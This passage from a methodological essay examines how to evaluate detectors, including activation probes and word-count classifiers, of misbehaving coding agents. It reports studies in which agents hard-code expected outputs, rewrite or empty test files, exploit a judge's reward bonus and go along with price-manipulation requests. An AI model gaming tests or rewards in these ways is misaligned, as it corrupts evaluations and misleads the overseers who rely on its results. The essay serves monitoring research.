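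This makes the results of Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, hard to interpret. They wanted to stop agents early in runs that were going to fail, and labelled each run by whether it eventually succeeded. Three small language models played a text-based crafting game and used a simulated online shop. A probe read the activations at the end of the agent's action in each round. In the crafting game, the probe's AUROC for predicting failure was already 0.86 after one round with Qwen-2.5-7B. In the shop, its AUROC with Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.59 after one round to 0.90 by the third.

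Ruan and colleagues kept all attempts at a task on the same side of the split, so the probe couldn't memorise how often a given task failed. It could still learn what difficult tasks have in common, such as recipes with many steps, and the scores compare runs from different tasks. In the early rounds, the probe also did much better than a classifier based on features such as output length and the number of error messages, but those features, unlike the activations, don't include the task itself.

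Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues use two real bug-fixing tasks to show how large this effect can be. One agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other only once. Suppose a predictor scores each run only by its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs of one failure and one success. In 81 pairs, the failure is on the hard task and the success is on the easy one, so the failure gets the higher score. In another 18, both runs are from the same task and get equal scores, which count as half. In the last pair, the success gets the higher score. The AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, even though the predictor can't distinguish between runs of the same task.

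They call this figure the pooled AUROC. The within-task AUROC uses only pairs in which the same model attempted the same task, and here it is 0.5. If *w* is the share of pairs of this kind, then

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}},$$

where *A*<sub>cross</sub> is the AUROC over all other pairs. In the example, *w* is 0.18. With thousands of tasks it almost vanishes, and in the main datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied it was below 0.1%. The pooled AUROC then contains practically no information about whether a detector can distinguish runs of the same task.

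Their largest dataset has about 80,000 runs by three Llama models on coding tasks, with labels from the benchmark's record of success or failure. They trained detectors on the first few turns of each run and compared them with the task's failure rate:

| What the prediction uses | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
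| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Only the task's failure rate | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The best pooled score came from the only method that uses nothing from the run itself. It scores each run by the failure rate of the other runs of the same task. The within-task scores rise with the number of turns, but fewer than half of the runs last for 20, so the rise could come from a change in which runs remain. To check this, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues followed the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns. The score still rose, from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. In a second dataset, with runs by a stronger model, the within-task score stayed at about 0.5 from 2 to 20 turns, while the pooled score was around 0.66.

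They also tested activation probes on two open models that had each attempted 500 tasks ten times. In the early turns, the average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. The same activations identified the software project almost perfectly, so they contained very little information about how the run would end despite containing plenty about the task.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues contrast this with Ruan and colleagues' result and suggest that early predictions of failure can reflect the difficulty of the task. This probably explains part of the 0.86, but it may not explain all of it, because Ruan and colleagues used small models. Failures by weaker models seem easier to predict, perhaps because a small model can make a visible mistake in the first round. Among 17 models in another of the datasets, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.5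 for the two strongest. Ruan and colleagues have four or eight attempts at every task, so they could find out whether difficulty explains their result by computing the within-task AUROC.

The same remedy works for hard-coding. The researcher runs the same agent several times on each task, cuts the runs at the same step, and compares each run that the regex matched only with runs of the same task that it didn't match. This takes a lot of data, because a task contributes nothing if all its runs have the same label. In Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' coding datasets, only 22% to 41% of model-task combinations had both successes and failures. If hard-coding is rare, the share with both labels could be much smaller.

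A detector that recognises only the task can still help a researcher identify which tasks need better tests or closer review, but it can't pick out which runs to look at within a task.

### Repeated phrasing, earlier onset and the margin

Comparing runs of the same task at the same step still leaves clues about the wording. An agent that writes "hardcode" at step 12 may have announced the same plan at step 8 in words that the pattern misses. The researcher can use a broader pattern to decide where to cut the text and keep the original pattern for the labels.

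*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* tests whether a probe is picking up the promises to share the secret that the target sometimes makes before sharing it. A language model flagged these promises in the test runs, after a list of keywords had proved unreliable. In gpt-oss-20b's runs, 5 of the 26 leaking calls followed a promise, and none of the 568 other calls did. Removing those five calls lowered the reasoning probe's AUROC only from 0.91 to 0.88, so the probe didn't depend on them.

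The behaviour can also begin before the agent mentions it. If an agent hard-codes the outputs at step 7 and first mentions it at step 12, steps 1 to 9 contain the hard-coding. Catching it there is what the researcher wanted, but the detector has recognised the behaviour rather than predicted it. The Reddit data has the same ambiguity, since a person can report a diagnosis years after receiving it. *RSDD-Time* (MacAvaney, Desmet and colleagues, 2018) annotated 598 diagnosis posts with information about time because earlier research had largely ignored it. For agents, the researcher can check the code from a sample of matched runs to find when the hard-coding first appears.

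No margin is right for every run, so it makes sense to try several. A short one may leave text in which the agent is already leading up to the match, and a long one removes evidence and loses more of the runs with early matches. With margins of zero, two and five steps, the run that matched at step 12 keeps 11, 9 and 6 steps. Using the same runs for every margin keeps the score from changing just because the early matches have dropped out. If the score falls sharply between margins of zero and two, the last two steps before the match contained most of the signal. Those steps may hold only the wording that leads up to "hardcode", or they may be where the agent started to hard-code. The scores alone can't distinguish these cases, but reading those two steps in a few dozen runs will often show which is true.

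## What do labels from a source with no shared text show?

Masking and window exclusion still use the regex labels, so a detector could do well on both tests by predicting which agents mention hard-coding. A researcher can instead leave the detector's input unchanged and score the detector against independent labels, whose source shares no text with that input. In the prime-number task, the researcher can run the agent's function on a value the agent never saw, such as n = 100, where the right answer is 541. Code that only returns 11 and 29 will fail, whatever the agent wrote about it.

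### How much does each label share with the text?

For a detector that reads the agent's messages, the usual label sources run from complete overlap to none:

| Source of the label | What it shares with the detector's input |
|---|---|
| The regex used for training | The text and the rule |
| A different regex | The text, but not the rule |
| A judge or person reading the transcript | The text, but no fixed rule |
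| The final files | Any code that the messages quote or describe |
| Hidden tests, exit codes and system records | No text, though the results depend on the agent's code |
| A condition assigned before the run | Nothing, unless the instructions stay in the input |

How independent a label source is depends on what the detector reads. If the detector also reads the agent's tool calls, its input includes the final files, because the agent wrote them through those calls. A rule that searches the code for `if n == 5` would then be as circular as the original regex. The transcript also shows the exit codes of commands the agent ran (the number a program returns when it ends, normally 0 for success), so a label based on an exit code should come from a test that runs after the agent has finished.

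A second regex, such as one for "expected values", is a weak check. A detector that learned to match the first regex will still score above 0.5 on the second if both sets of words tend to appear in the same runs. They probably do, since wordy agents are more likely to use both.

### What a judge adds

A judge can recognise hard-coding that an agent describes in unexpected words, and can tell that "I should not hardcode this" is not a case of it. A detector that has copied the regex's mistakes therefore scores lower against the judge's labels. Young's comparison of regexes and judges suggests that the difference could be considerable.

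But the judge sees only the transcript. If an agent hard-codes the outputs and writes that it has "implemented the function", a judge that reads only the messages will probably label the run honest, and so will the detector. Their shared mistake then counts as a success when AUROC is computed against the judge labels. A person reading the same messages could be misled in the same way. An April 2026 paper on a monitor called the "cognitive companion" lists its own judge-derived labels as a threat to validity for a similar reason.

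A judge's labels are more independent of the text if the judge also receives evidence that the detector doesn't, such as hidden test results. They still aren't fully independent, because the judge reads the text too and may weigh it more heavily than that evidence.

### How an assigned condition leaks

The researcher can also decide the label before the run starts, for instance by telling half the agents to hard-code the outputs. No later text can influence the label. According to Jiang and colleagues, Wilhelm and colleagues did something similar in 2026 when they labelled each run by whether a "hacking" or a "control" version of a model had produced it.

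If the instruction stays in the detector's input, the detector can predict the label just by finding it. Removing it may not be enough, because the agent can repeat it later. Belenky and colleagues still found signs of such instructions in a third of their rewritten transcripts. As with masking, using an activation probe also requires rerunning the model without the instruction. If the labels come from using two versions of a model, the detector could learn any difference in their writing style.

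The condition may also predict behaviour poorly. Jiang and colleagues told a coding agent to make the tests pass "by any means necessary". When the agent could edit the tests, it took a shortcut in 16.3% of runs with those words and 19.5% without them. When the tests were read-only, the instructions also said that printing the expected outputs was acceptable, and the agent took a shortcut in 21.6% of runs, compared with 0.9% without that permission.

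If a researcher mixes equal numbers of runs with and without the permission, a detector that only recognises which runs had it would score 1.0 against the assigned condition, with either read-only or editable tests. It would score 0.76 against the shortcuts themselves with read-only tests and 0.47 with editable ones.

### Training on the regex, testing on something else

In the strongest design, the researcher trains the detector on the regex labels, tests it on independent labels, and then reads the runs on which the detector and the regex disagree.

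In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, 200 hard-code the outputs. Suppose 150 of these pass the two visible tests and fail a hidden one, while the other 50 contain a mistake and fail the visible tests too. Another 40 runs are honest but have a bug that only a hidden test exposes. The label "passes the visible tests and fails a hidden one" is then positive for 190 runs.

A detector that flags exactly the 200 hard-coded runs catches 150 of the 190 positives and does not flag 760 of the 810 negatives, so its AUROC is (0.79 + 0.94)/2 = 0.86. Suppose the pattern matches hard-coded runs at the same rate whether or not they pass the tests, and the same is true of honest runs. A detector that copies the pattern then has an AUROC of 0.70.

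| Labels used for the test | Detector that copies the regex | Perfect detector of hard-coding |
|---|---|---|
| Regex | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Hidden tests | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Correct labels for every run | 0.78 | 1.00 |

The hidden-test labels are about as inaccurate as the regex labels, as measured by a perfect detector's score on each. But the errors in the hidden-test labels are unrelated to the words the regex matches, so copying the regex no longer gives a detector an advantage.

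The baseline for a detector is therefore the regex's own score on the independent labels, 0.70 here, rather than 0.5. If a detector also scores about 0.70, there is no evidence that it learned more than the pattern, even if it reached 0.99 on the regex labels. A detector that scores clearly higher must be using something other than the match. A lower score suggests that it copied the pattern badly or learned words that go with mentions of hard-coding, such as "password". If the regex itself scores about 0.5, either the pattern is useless or the independent label measures something else, and the researcher has to find out which before judging any detector.

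A sharper version of the test uses only runs that the pattern doesn't match. A copy of the regex gives all of these runs the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5, and anything reliably above that is evidence that the detector finds silent cases. This improvement can be easy to miss in the overall AUROC. With correct labels, there are 200 × 800 = 160,000 pairs of one hard-coded and one honest run, and in 80 × 770 = 61,600 of them the pattern matches neither run. If a detector ranks 70% of those 61,600 pairs correctly and ranks the rest of the 160,000 as the regex does, the overall AUROC rises only from 0.78 to 0.86.

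### Reading the disagreements

To compare the detector with the regex run by run, the researcher can set the detector's threshold so that it also flags 150 runs. Suppose both flag the same 130 runs. Each then flags 20 runs that the other doesn't. The researcher reads all 40, mixed with some on which the two agree, without knowing which method flagged what. The researcher should check the code and hidden-test results as well as the messages, because labels based on the messages alone would again come from the shared text.

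Of the 850 runs without a match, 80 have hard-coded outputs, so 20 picked at random would include about two. If the reader finds hard-coding in 12 of the 20 runs the detector picked, the detector has clearly learned to find cases the regex misses. If nearly all 20 are honest runs in which the agent talks at length about tests or passwords, the detector has learned to recognize language that tends to appear alongside the matched words.

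The 20 runs that only the regex flags are informative in the same way. About four of them would be honest by chance. If 15 are honest, the detector has learned to reject false matches, perhaps including negations. If most contain hard-coding, the detector is missing cases that the regex catches.

If the detector agrees with the regex on all 150 runs, there are no disagreements to read, which is itself a bad sign. Disagreements can't reveal cases that both methods missed, so the researcher also needs to read a random sample of the 830 runs that neither flagged.

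### Attempts and successes in 173,561 coding runs

Jiang and colleagues trained detectors on one kind of label and tested them on another. Their dataset has 173,561 runs in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked on competition programming problems. The agent had up to three turns to write a solution, and in the editable version it could also rewrite the test file. Twelve hidden test cases per problem checked whether the solution worked.

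Neither kind of label comes from a regex. GPT-5.4 acted as judge and received the problem, the original and final test files, the final code and the test results. The *attempt label* is positive if the final files show tampering with the tests, hard-coded outputs, special-casing or some other way around the evaluation. The *outcome label* also requires the shortcut to succeed:

$$y_{\text{outcome}} = y_{\text{attempt}} \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{passes the visible tests and fails a hidden one}].$$

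An agent that deletes one failing test but still fails another has attempted a shortcut without succeeding. A shortcut that happens to pass the hidden tests also counts only as an attempt, and this occurred in 150 of the read-only runs. The detectors receive much of what the judge read, including the final code, but not the hidden-test results. The attempt label is therefore a judge label, though a well-informed one, while the outcome label also depends on the hidden-test results, which come from outside the text.

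The results for editable tests, as AUROC within each problem, depend heavily on which label the researchers used for training:

| Detector | Trained on attempts: tested on attempts | Trained on attempts: tested on outcomes | Trained on outcomes: tested on attempts | Trained on outcomes: tested on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.946 | 0.676 | 0.331 | 0.789 |
| CodeBERT | 0.981 | 0.756 | 0.252 | 0.737 |
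| Probe, mean of the eight highest token scores | 0.981 | 0.721 | 0.650 | 0.968 |
| Probe on a second pass over the final files | 0.998 | 0.819 | 0.133 | 0.927 |

Across the seven detectors compared, those trained on outcomes scored only 0.13 to 0.65 at ranking attempts, while those trained on attempts scored 0.95 to 0.998. The last probe in the table scores 0.927 on outcomes, but on attempts it gives the honest run the higher score in about 87% of pairs.

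This is probably because few attempts to rewrite the tests succeeded. In the editable part of the training split, 11,003 runs contain an attempt, and only 294 of those have a positive outcome label. A detector trained on outcomes therefore learns to treat 97% of the attempts as negatives.

Another possible explanation was that the detectors lacked examples of tampering, since 97.6% of the positive outcomes in training came from the read-only version. Jiang and colleagues checked this by training only on editable runs, with 294 positives each for attempts and outcomes, drawn from the same problems. A probe on the agent's activations scored 0.94 on attempts when trained on attempts and 0.44 when trained on outcomes. A probe that reads the model's activations after a question about its honesty scored 0.99 and 0.18.

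The outcome-trained probes distinguished successful shortcuts from honest solutions that passed (0.85 and 0.93), but not unsuccessful shortcuts from honest solutions that failed (0.47 and 0.16).

The gap was much smaller with read-only tests, at most 0.15 even among runs that failed the visible tests. That fits the explanation, because about 79% of the read-only attempts in the test split succeeded, so the two labels mostly agree. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern as Qwen on editable tests, where detectors trained on outcome labels scored 0.45 to 0.70 and those trained on attempt labels scored 0.84 to 0.995.

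An independent label can therefore make a good detector look bad. The detectors trained on attempts recognised attempts very well but scored only 0.68 to 0.82 on outcomes. The outcome label may be the better choice for measuring how much cheating inflates a benchmark score, but not for catching agents that try to cheat.

### How good are the judge's labels?

Jiang and colleagues checked the attempt labels in two ways. Gemini-2.5-pro judged 107,035 runs from earlier batches and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 95.9% of them (kappa 0.90). A human annotator who was not an author then labelled 305 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with the final labels on 97.0% (kappa 0.94).

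The judge disagreed with the annotator nine times. Two of these were clear errors by the judge, which had flagged a program for always printing the same answer when that answer was correct for every input. Five concerned edits to the test file that the annotator didn't count as shortcuts, and two were borderline cases of special-casing. The annotator used a language model to help read the code, so even this check was partly automated. In both checks, readers of the same files mostly reached the same verdict, which supports the judge's reading but doesn't make the labels independent of the files.

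A comparison with an execution record comes closer to that. For 319 runs from a later training experiment, all of which passed the visible tests, a rule flagged solutions that gave wrong answers on hidden inputs by printing a visible answer, a constant or nothing. It flagged 119 runs, and the judge confirmed 82. The other 37 were honest programs that timed out, crashed or had a bug that made them print a constant. The judge also found seven cases of special-casing that the rule had missed. With the judge as the reference, the rule's precision is 69% and its recall 92%. A rule based on hidden tests thus makes plenty of mistakes of its own. (The judge saw some of the hidden outputs too, so the two sources weren't entirely separate.)

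One baseline uses 15 features that describe how the agent changed the test file, such as how many cases it removed. The comparison code that produced these features also gave the judge a category for the change, so the baseline and the judge share more than the files. On editable tests, this baseline scored 0.988. Some of that score could come from the shared code, but most of it probably doesn't, because the agent changed the tests in 98.2% of the positives there and a simple flag for any change already scored 0.920. On read-only tests, where the features never vary, the baseline scored exactly 0.5.

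A variant of that baseline, left out of the final comparison, had a worse problem because its score reflected how the researchers chose runs for labelling. At first, the judge saw only runs that had passed the visible tests or changed the test file and whose solution had at least 20 characters. All other runs counted as negative. One of the variant's features was switched on only for runs the judge had seen, and the variant scored 0.883 on read-only tests, where the other features contain no information.

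### Better labels reverse a ranking

The original selection also missed many shortcuts. In a random sample of 1,000 unjudged runs with editable tests, 104 contained one, and in 99 of those the agent had emptied or gutted the test file without writing a solution. The minimum length had excluded these runs. Jiang and colleagues then had the judge read all runs of that kind, as well as every read-only run that had failed the visible tests. This added 8,413 positives, or 4.8% of the collection. The remaining 36,661 unjudged runs kept their negative labels, and a check of 901 of them found five shortcuts.

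The correction produced something close to the strongest design. Detectors already trained on the incomplete labels could now be tested on better ones. For read-only tests, the AUROCs of three probes were:

| How the probe combines the tokens | Incomplete labels | Completed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Averages and last tokens | 0.995 | 0.977 |
| Mean of the eight highest scores | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| Learned weighting of all tokens | 0.975 | 0.996 |

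The incomplete labels put the three probes in the wrong order, much as the regex labels did with the hypothetical detectors of hard-coding. The probe with learned weights had looked worst partly because it ranked failed attempts above honest failures, which counted as a mistake under the incomplete labels. According to Jiang and colleagues, the probe based on averages and last tokens had partly learned whether a run passed the tests.

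Detectors did not consistently go beyond their training labels, though. On runs with emptied test files, the probe based on averages scored 0.16, so it had learned to reproduce the wrong labels. The probe that uses the eight highest scores reached 0.80 on the same runs.

### When the code doesn't name the shortcut

A detector that combines three probes with a set of code features reached an AUROC of 0.997 for attempts after training on the completed labels. But in the read-only runs, 93% of the cheating solutions contain a comment that mentions the shortcut. A regex would probably find most of these solutions, so 0.997 alone doesn't show that the detector can work without such comments.

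A test on the later training experiment is more informative. The probe with learned weights scored 0.989 on 3,463 runs that had passed the visible tests. Jiang and colleagues then kept only the 2,132 runs whose code contained none of eight telltale terms, including "hardcode", "expected" and "special case". The probe still scored 0.980 on these runs, 233 of which the judge had labelled as cheating. A detector that only copied a regex for those terms would have scored 0.5, though paraphrases could remain in the code. When Jiang and colleagues used a word-based detector as a training penalty, its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.14.

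### Withholding the indicators

Researchers can also reduce the overlap by removing the labelling data from the detector's input. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on answers that a language-model judge scored against written criteria. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a particular feature, such as self-praise. In six training runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and the detectors had to identify the training step at which this began.

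Wang and colleagues set the reference step using two signals, each of which had to reach a threshold: the gap between the scores with and without the bonus, and the share of high-scoring answers with the rewarded feature. They then removed the separate quality score, the bonus, every indicator of the feature and the reference steps from a copy of the logs before giving it to the detectors. The cleaned copy still contained the prompts, answers, criteria and total scores.

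The best detector was a language-model agent that could search the logs and run its own calculations. Its answers were off by an average of 20 steps, and the reference steps ranged from 68 to 478. Two simpler monitors, which read each training step separately, each missed three of the six cases.

Removing the indicators prevents a detector from looking up the answer, but some overlap remains. The gap between the two scores equals 0.5 times the share of answers in which the second judge found the feature. Both signals therefore measure how often the feature appears in answers that the detector also reads. The detector still has to work out which feature matters, so the task isn't trivial, but its reference step is closer to a judge label than to a hidden test.

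### Relabelling by a second procedure

Detectors can also be circular when they and their labels both depend on a model's internals rather than on the same words. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) asked whether models represent which steps of a mathematical solution matter. They called a step important if the model could no longer reach the right answer without it. Since they couldn't try every combination of steps, they removed steps in an order based on gradients, which measure how strongly each step affects the model's predictions for later ones.

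A probe on the model's activations predicted the resulting labels with at least 80% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Both the labels and the probe's input depended on the model's internals, so the probe might have been recovering the gradient ranking.

To test this, Nikankin and colleagues made new labels by removing steps in random order and trained new probes on them. These probes were 74.9% to 82.6% accurate across five models and two datasets, compared with 50% for randomly assigned labels. On the larger dataset, accuracy was within three points of the original results. On the smaller one, it was two to six points lower for every model. The gradient ranking may have raised the original accuracy a little there, or the random order may have produced noisier labels.

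Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the probes detect whether a step can be removed, not the ranking. The evidence mostly supports this, though testing the original probes on the new labels would have been more direct. Both procedures still apply the same test to each removal. The model must answer correctly at least four times out of five, and the shortened text must remain plausible to the model. Sharing that test is acceptable because it is the paper's definition of an important step.

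A second regex for hard-coding wouldn't have that justification, because the agent's wording doesn't define hard-coding. Relabelling the runs with hidden tests would be a better equivalent.

### Rare positives and shared causes

Independent labels often leave few positives to test on. The editable test split in Jiang and colleagues' data has 333 positive outcomes, but they come from only 20 problems, and 80% come from just three. The word-count classifier's score of 0.79 on outcomes therefore has a 95% confidence interval from 0.69 to 0.87. Without permission to take shortcuts, the agent took only 37 shortcuts in 4,000 read-only runs. At that rate, collecting 100 positives would take about 11,000 runs.

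The label and the text can also have a common cause even when they share no words. For example, a hard problem makes both a failed hidden test and a long transcript full of error messages more likely. Within-task AUROC removes differences between problems, but an agent can still get stuck in one run and not in another, which can affect both the test result and the transcript.

One such difference between runs of the same problem is whether they pass the visible tests. With read-only tests, most shortcut attempts passed and most other runs didn't, so a rule based only on whether a run passed scored 0.742 within problems. Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on passing runs alone, where that rule scores 0.5, and their probes still scored at least 0.993. With editable tests, only 17 problems had both shortcut attempts and other runs among their passing runs. On those problems, the probe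 that uses the eight highest token scores fell from 0.981 to 0.906, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.815 to 0.981.

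## Does an activation probe find more than the words alone?

Testing an activation probe against independent labels shows how well it recognises hard-coding, but not whether a text classifier would do as well. A text classifier needs only the transcript, while a probe needs access to the model's internals. Researchers often justify this requirement by arguing that a probe can detect something the agent didn't write down, such as an intention to cheat.

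Regex labels make it hard to test whether an activation probe finds more than the words alone. A classifier that counts words can score 1.0 on these labels, and when it does, a probe cannot score higher. If the probe scores 1.0 too, it may have used only the matched words, which the activations also encode.

A fixed model computes its activations from the text, so some text classifier could in principle match any probe, if only by running a copy of the model. A probe can still beat a simple text classifier, because the model has already computed things that are hard to get from word counts, such as whether a calculation is right. A probe that finds "more than the words" has therefore found more than a particular text classifier did.

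### The text-only baseline

The usual text-only baseline is the simplest kind of text classifier, a logistic regression on word counts with TF-IDF weighting. If *N* is the number of transcripts and *n*ₜ the number that contain the word *t*, the weight of *t* in transcript *d* is

$$\text{weight}(t,d)=\text{count}(t,d)\cdot\ln\frac{N}{n_t}.$$

Suppose that among 1,000 runs, "the" occurs in all of them, "test" in 900 and "hardcode" in 100. Each occurrence of "the" then adds nothing, each "test" adds 0.11 and each "hardcode" adds 2.30. (Common software adds small constants to the formula.)

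To compare the baseline and the probe fairly, the researcher should use the same runs, labels and train-test split for both. If the researcher tries the probe at 40 layers, they should choose the layer using validation data, because the best of 40 test scores is partly due to luck.

The probe and the word-count baseline also need to use the same text, which is easier to get wrong. The activations at one token contain information from everything before it, so averaging them over an agent's last message gives the probe information from the whole transcript. The baseline should therefore count the words in the whole transcript up to the end of that message, perhaps with separate counts for the message itself. If the agent writes private reasoning and the probe's model processes it, the baseline should include that too.

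### Shuffled labels and control tasks

To check that a probe isn't just memorising its training examples, researchers shuffle the labels among the runs and train it again, as Jalal-Kamali did. If the retrained probe scores far above 0.5, its score reflects memorisation, for example because the researcher tested it on runs from its training set.

A circular probe passes the shuffled-label check. Before shuffling, all 150 runs that match the pattern have a positive label. Afterwards, only about 15% of them do, the same share as among the other 850 runs. The word "hardcode" no longer predicts the label, so the score of a probe that copies the regex falls from 1.0 to about 0.5. The score of a probe that recognises real hard-coding would also fall to about 0.5, because shuffling breaks every link between the text and the labels, whether the link comes from the agent's behaviour or only from the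 matched words.

The best-known test of a probe on meaningless labels is the *control task*, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. They studied probes for grammatical properties such as parts of speech. In a control task, each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears, so "dog" might belong to class 3 in every sentence. Unlike shuffled labels, these labels carry over to new sentences, but a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang called a probe selective if it did well on the real task and badly on the control task.

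A regex label resembles a control task because both depend only on which words appear. A better check than shuffling is therefore to train the same kind of probe to detect an unrelated word. The researcher picks a word that occurs in about 150 of the runs and labels each run by whether it contains that word. If the new probe also reaches 0.99, the ability to detect words is enough to explain the 0.99 on the hard-coding regex. If it does badly, the hard-coding probe probably relied on something else as well, such as the words that usually surround "hardcode".

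### Where words are nearly enough

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied agents that ask needless questions. The agent receives a one-line request, such as "Ship the Sam draft now", and a list of three items. It must reply with an action or a question. Asking is a mistake if only one item fits the request, and four of the five models asked in 84% to 90% of such cases.

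A fixed rule labelled the replies, using the correct answer to each request. Human annotators who judged the same episodes blind agreed closely with its labels (kappa 0.90 to 0.97). The researchers collected three sets of 300 scenario pairs for each of four models and one set for the fifth. The probe used the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model generated the reply, so it couldn't rely on the word that marks a question in the reply.

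Probes on the best layer of every model reached an AUROC between 0.997 and 1.0. On Qwen2.5-3B, however, a baseline without activations reached 0.93 to 0.99 using word counts and a few facts about the list, such as the position of the right item. The models always output their most likely next token, so the prompt fully determined the reply, apparently in large part through simple features. Zavattari and colleagues required shuffled labels to score at chance, but that check couldn't have shown how well the words alone would do. They sensibly conclude that "Decodability is not the finding" and instead rest their claims on experiments that change the activations.

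A baseline can also match a probe on one category but not on others. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to label passages of mathematical reasoning with one of eight operations, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic. They took 500 to 700 correct solutions per model and dataset, then trained on at most 300 passages per operation and tested on at most 60. GPT-5's labels were fairly noisy, matching the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 passages.

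Averaged over the operations, the probes had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.94 on the three models' solutions, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for the better of two word-count classifiers. The exception was decomposition, in which the model splits a problem into smaller ones. There the words did slightly better than the activations on AUPRC, which measures how precise a detector remains as it finds more of the positives. Jeong and colleagues attribute this to stereotyped phrasing. Agents that announce a shortcut often use stock phrases too, so word counts could easily do as well as a probe for hard-coding, or slightly better.

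### Where the probe leads

Margolin (2026), in *A Push Down the Mountain*, gave Gemma 3 12B the role of a silver trader in a simulation based on a real court case. A trader at another bank repeatedly asks it to help move the price. The label is positive if the agent's next order trades in the requested direction, as it did after 286 of 1,710 requests. Such a trade doesn't prove that the agent meant to collude, but the probe takes its reading before the agent writes the order that determines the label.

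The probe's overall AUROC was 0.93, which sounds impressive until one learns that the date, the framing of the request and the agent's earlier behaviour gave 0.90 on their own. The agent was much more likely to go along with early requests. Comparing only requests from the same date removes that advantage:

| What the prediction uses | Requests on the same date | First request only |
|---|---|---|
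| Framing and earlier behaviour | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Word counts from the conversation | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Activations | 0.83 | 0.79 |

The probe scores 0.05 and 0.08 higher than the word counts, though Margolin gives no confidence interval for either gap. A simpler probe, based on the difference between the two groups' average activations, did no better than the date alone.

The agent's statements were almost useless for telling whether it went along. Blind graders found verbal agreement in 7% of the cases where it did and 10% of those where it didn't. A regex for phrases of agreement would therefore have produced labels with little relation to the trades, and a probe could still have learned to predict those labels very well.

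Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, tested probes on deliberately misleading wording. They classified requests to an AI assistant by three yes-or-no properties: whether the request needs outside information, whether the assistant must process that information, and whether it must change something in the world. One request mentions a report called "Current Stock" that lists 44 USB-C cables, then asks how many cables are in the report. This sounds as though it requires a live inventory, but the request already contains the answer.

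The labels came from the design of the queries, many of which language models had written, and another language model reviewed them. All methods trained on the same 1,600 queries. The table gives the share of test queries for which a method got all three properties right:

| Method | 920 ordinary queries | 220 misleading queries |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Sequences of words and characters | 86.0% | 35.9% |
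| Sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |
| Probes on four language models | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |

Sentence embeddings are vectors that a separate, smaller model computes to represent a sentence's meaning. The comparison is unusually fair because each method had the same short query. The probes' lead of about 20 points on misleading queries is good evidence that they use more than the surface cues these baselines exploit. But the probes also lost more than 30 points when the wording became misleading, so they clearly depend on such cues to some extent.

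The widest gap is in *ROM* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which aims to stop reasoning models from continuing after they have solved a problem. With help from GPT-4o, the researchers split solutions into attempts and checked each answer against the reference. They counted everything after the first correct attempt as overthinking. From 61 responses to maths problems, they took the last 20 tokens before that boundary and the first 20 after it, and classified each token as before or after. Their probe was right 85.9% of the time, compared with 63.4% for a classifier based on single words and word pairs in the same windows, and 50% for guessing.

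Token position predicted nothing (50.3% accuracy), so it doesn't explain the probe's result. Wang and colleagues also used a linear regression to remove the part of the activations that the word features could predict, and a probe on what remained was still right 84.6% of the time. The words in the window evidently explain little of the probe's result.

### When the baseline is too weak

The word classifier saw only those 20-token windows. Recognizing that a correct solution has just ended requires the problem and the solution, which lie mostly outside the window. The activations inside the window carry information from all the earlier text, so much of the 22-point gap could come from the probe having access to more text rather than from anything absent from the text. Removing the window's words from the activations doesn't fix this, because the information from the earlier text remains.

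The same applies to the comparison of reasoning operations, where the baselines counted words in each passage while the activations also reflected the text before it. Jeong and colleagues showed this by preventing the first token of a passage from attending to the preceding 30 tokens, which weakened the signal for the passage's operation. A baseline that included the preceding text might narrow the gap.

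Wang and colleagues also ran a more demanding test, comparing the text after correct solutions with the text after incorrect ones, which often end with similar phrases such as "Therefore, the answer is". On 725 endings, of which only 29 were incorrect, a probe had an AUROC of 0.87 and a word classifier 0.54. The probe must have had some information about whether the answer was right. But a different model, QwQ, had written these solutions, and the probe used the activations of Qwen3-8B as it processed them. The probe therefore found information that Qwen3-8B had computed from the text, rather than information available only inside QwQ.

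In the data of Jiang and colleagues, one probe recognised attempted shortcuts better than word counts did, but CodeBERT, a stronger text classifier, matched the probe. Had they tested only word counts, they might have credited the activations with information that can also be found in the text.

Before Choo and colleagues accepted a misleading query, Claude Sonnet 5 had to predict its three properties from the text without seeing the intended labels. A strong model can therefore get nearly all of them right from the words, including the 38% or more that the probes got wrong. The probes found information that word counts missed, but that information was still in the text.

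Choo and colleagues also emphasise that the probes identify the requirements more reliably than the models' own answers do, and so call the requirements "structured but silent". When asked to classify the ordinary queries in words, with four examples in the prompt, the four models got all three properties right only 54% to 69% of the time. Plain word counts reached 83% on the same queries. The probes and the word classifiers both had 1,600 labelled examples, which explains at least part of their lead over a model with four. Choo and colleagues acknowledge the unequal conditions, and their result is weak evidence that the models have knowledge they can't express.

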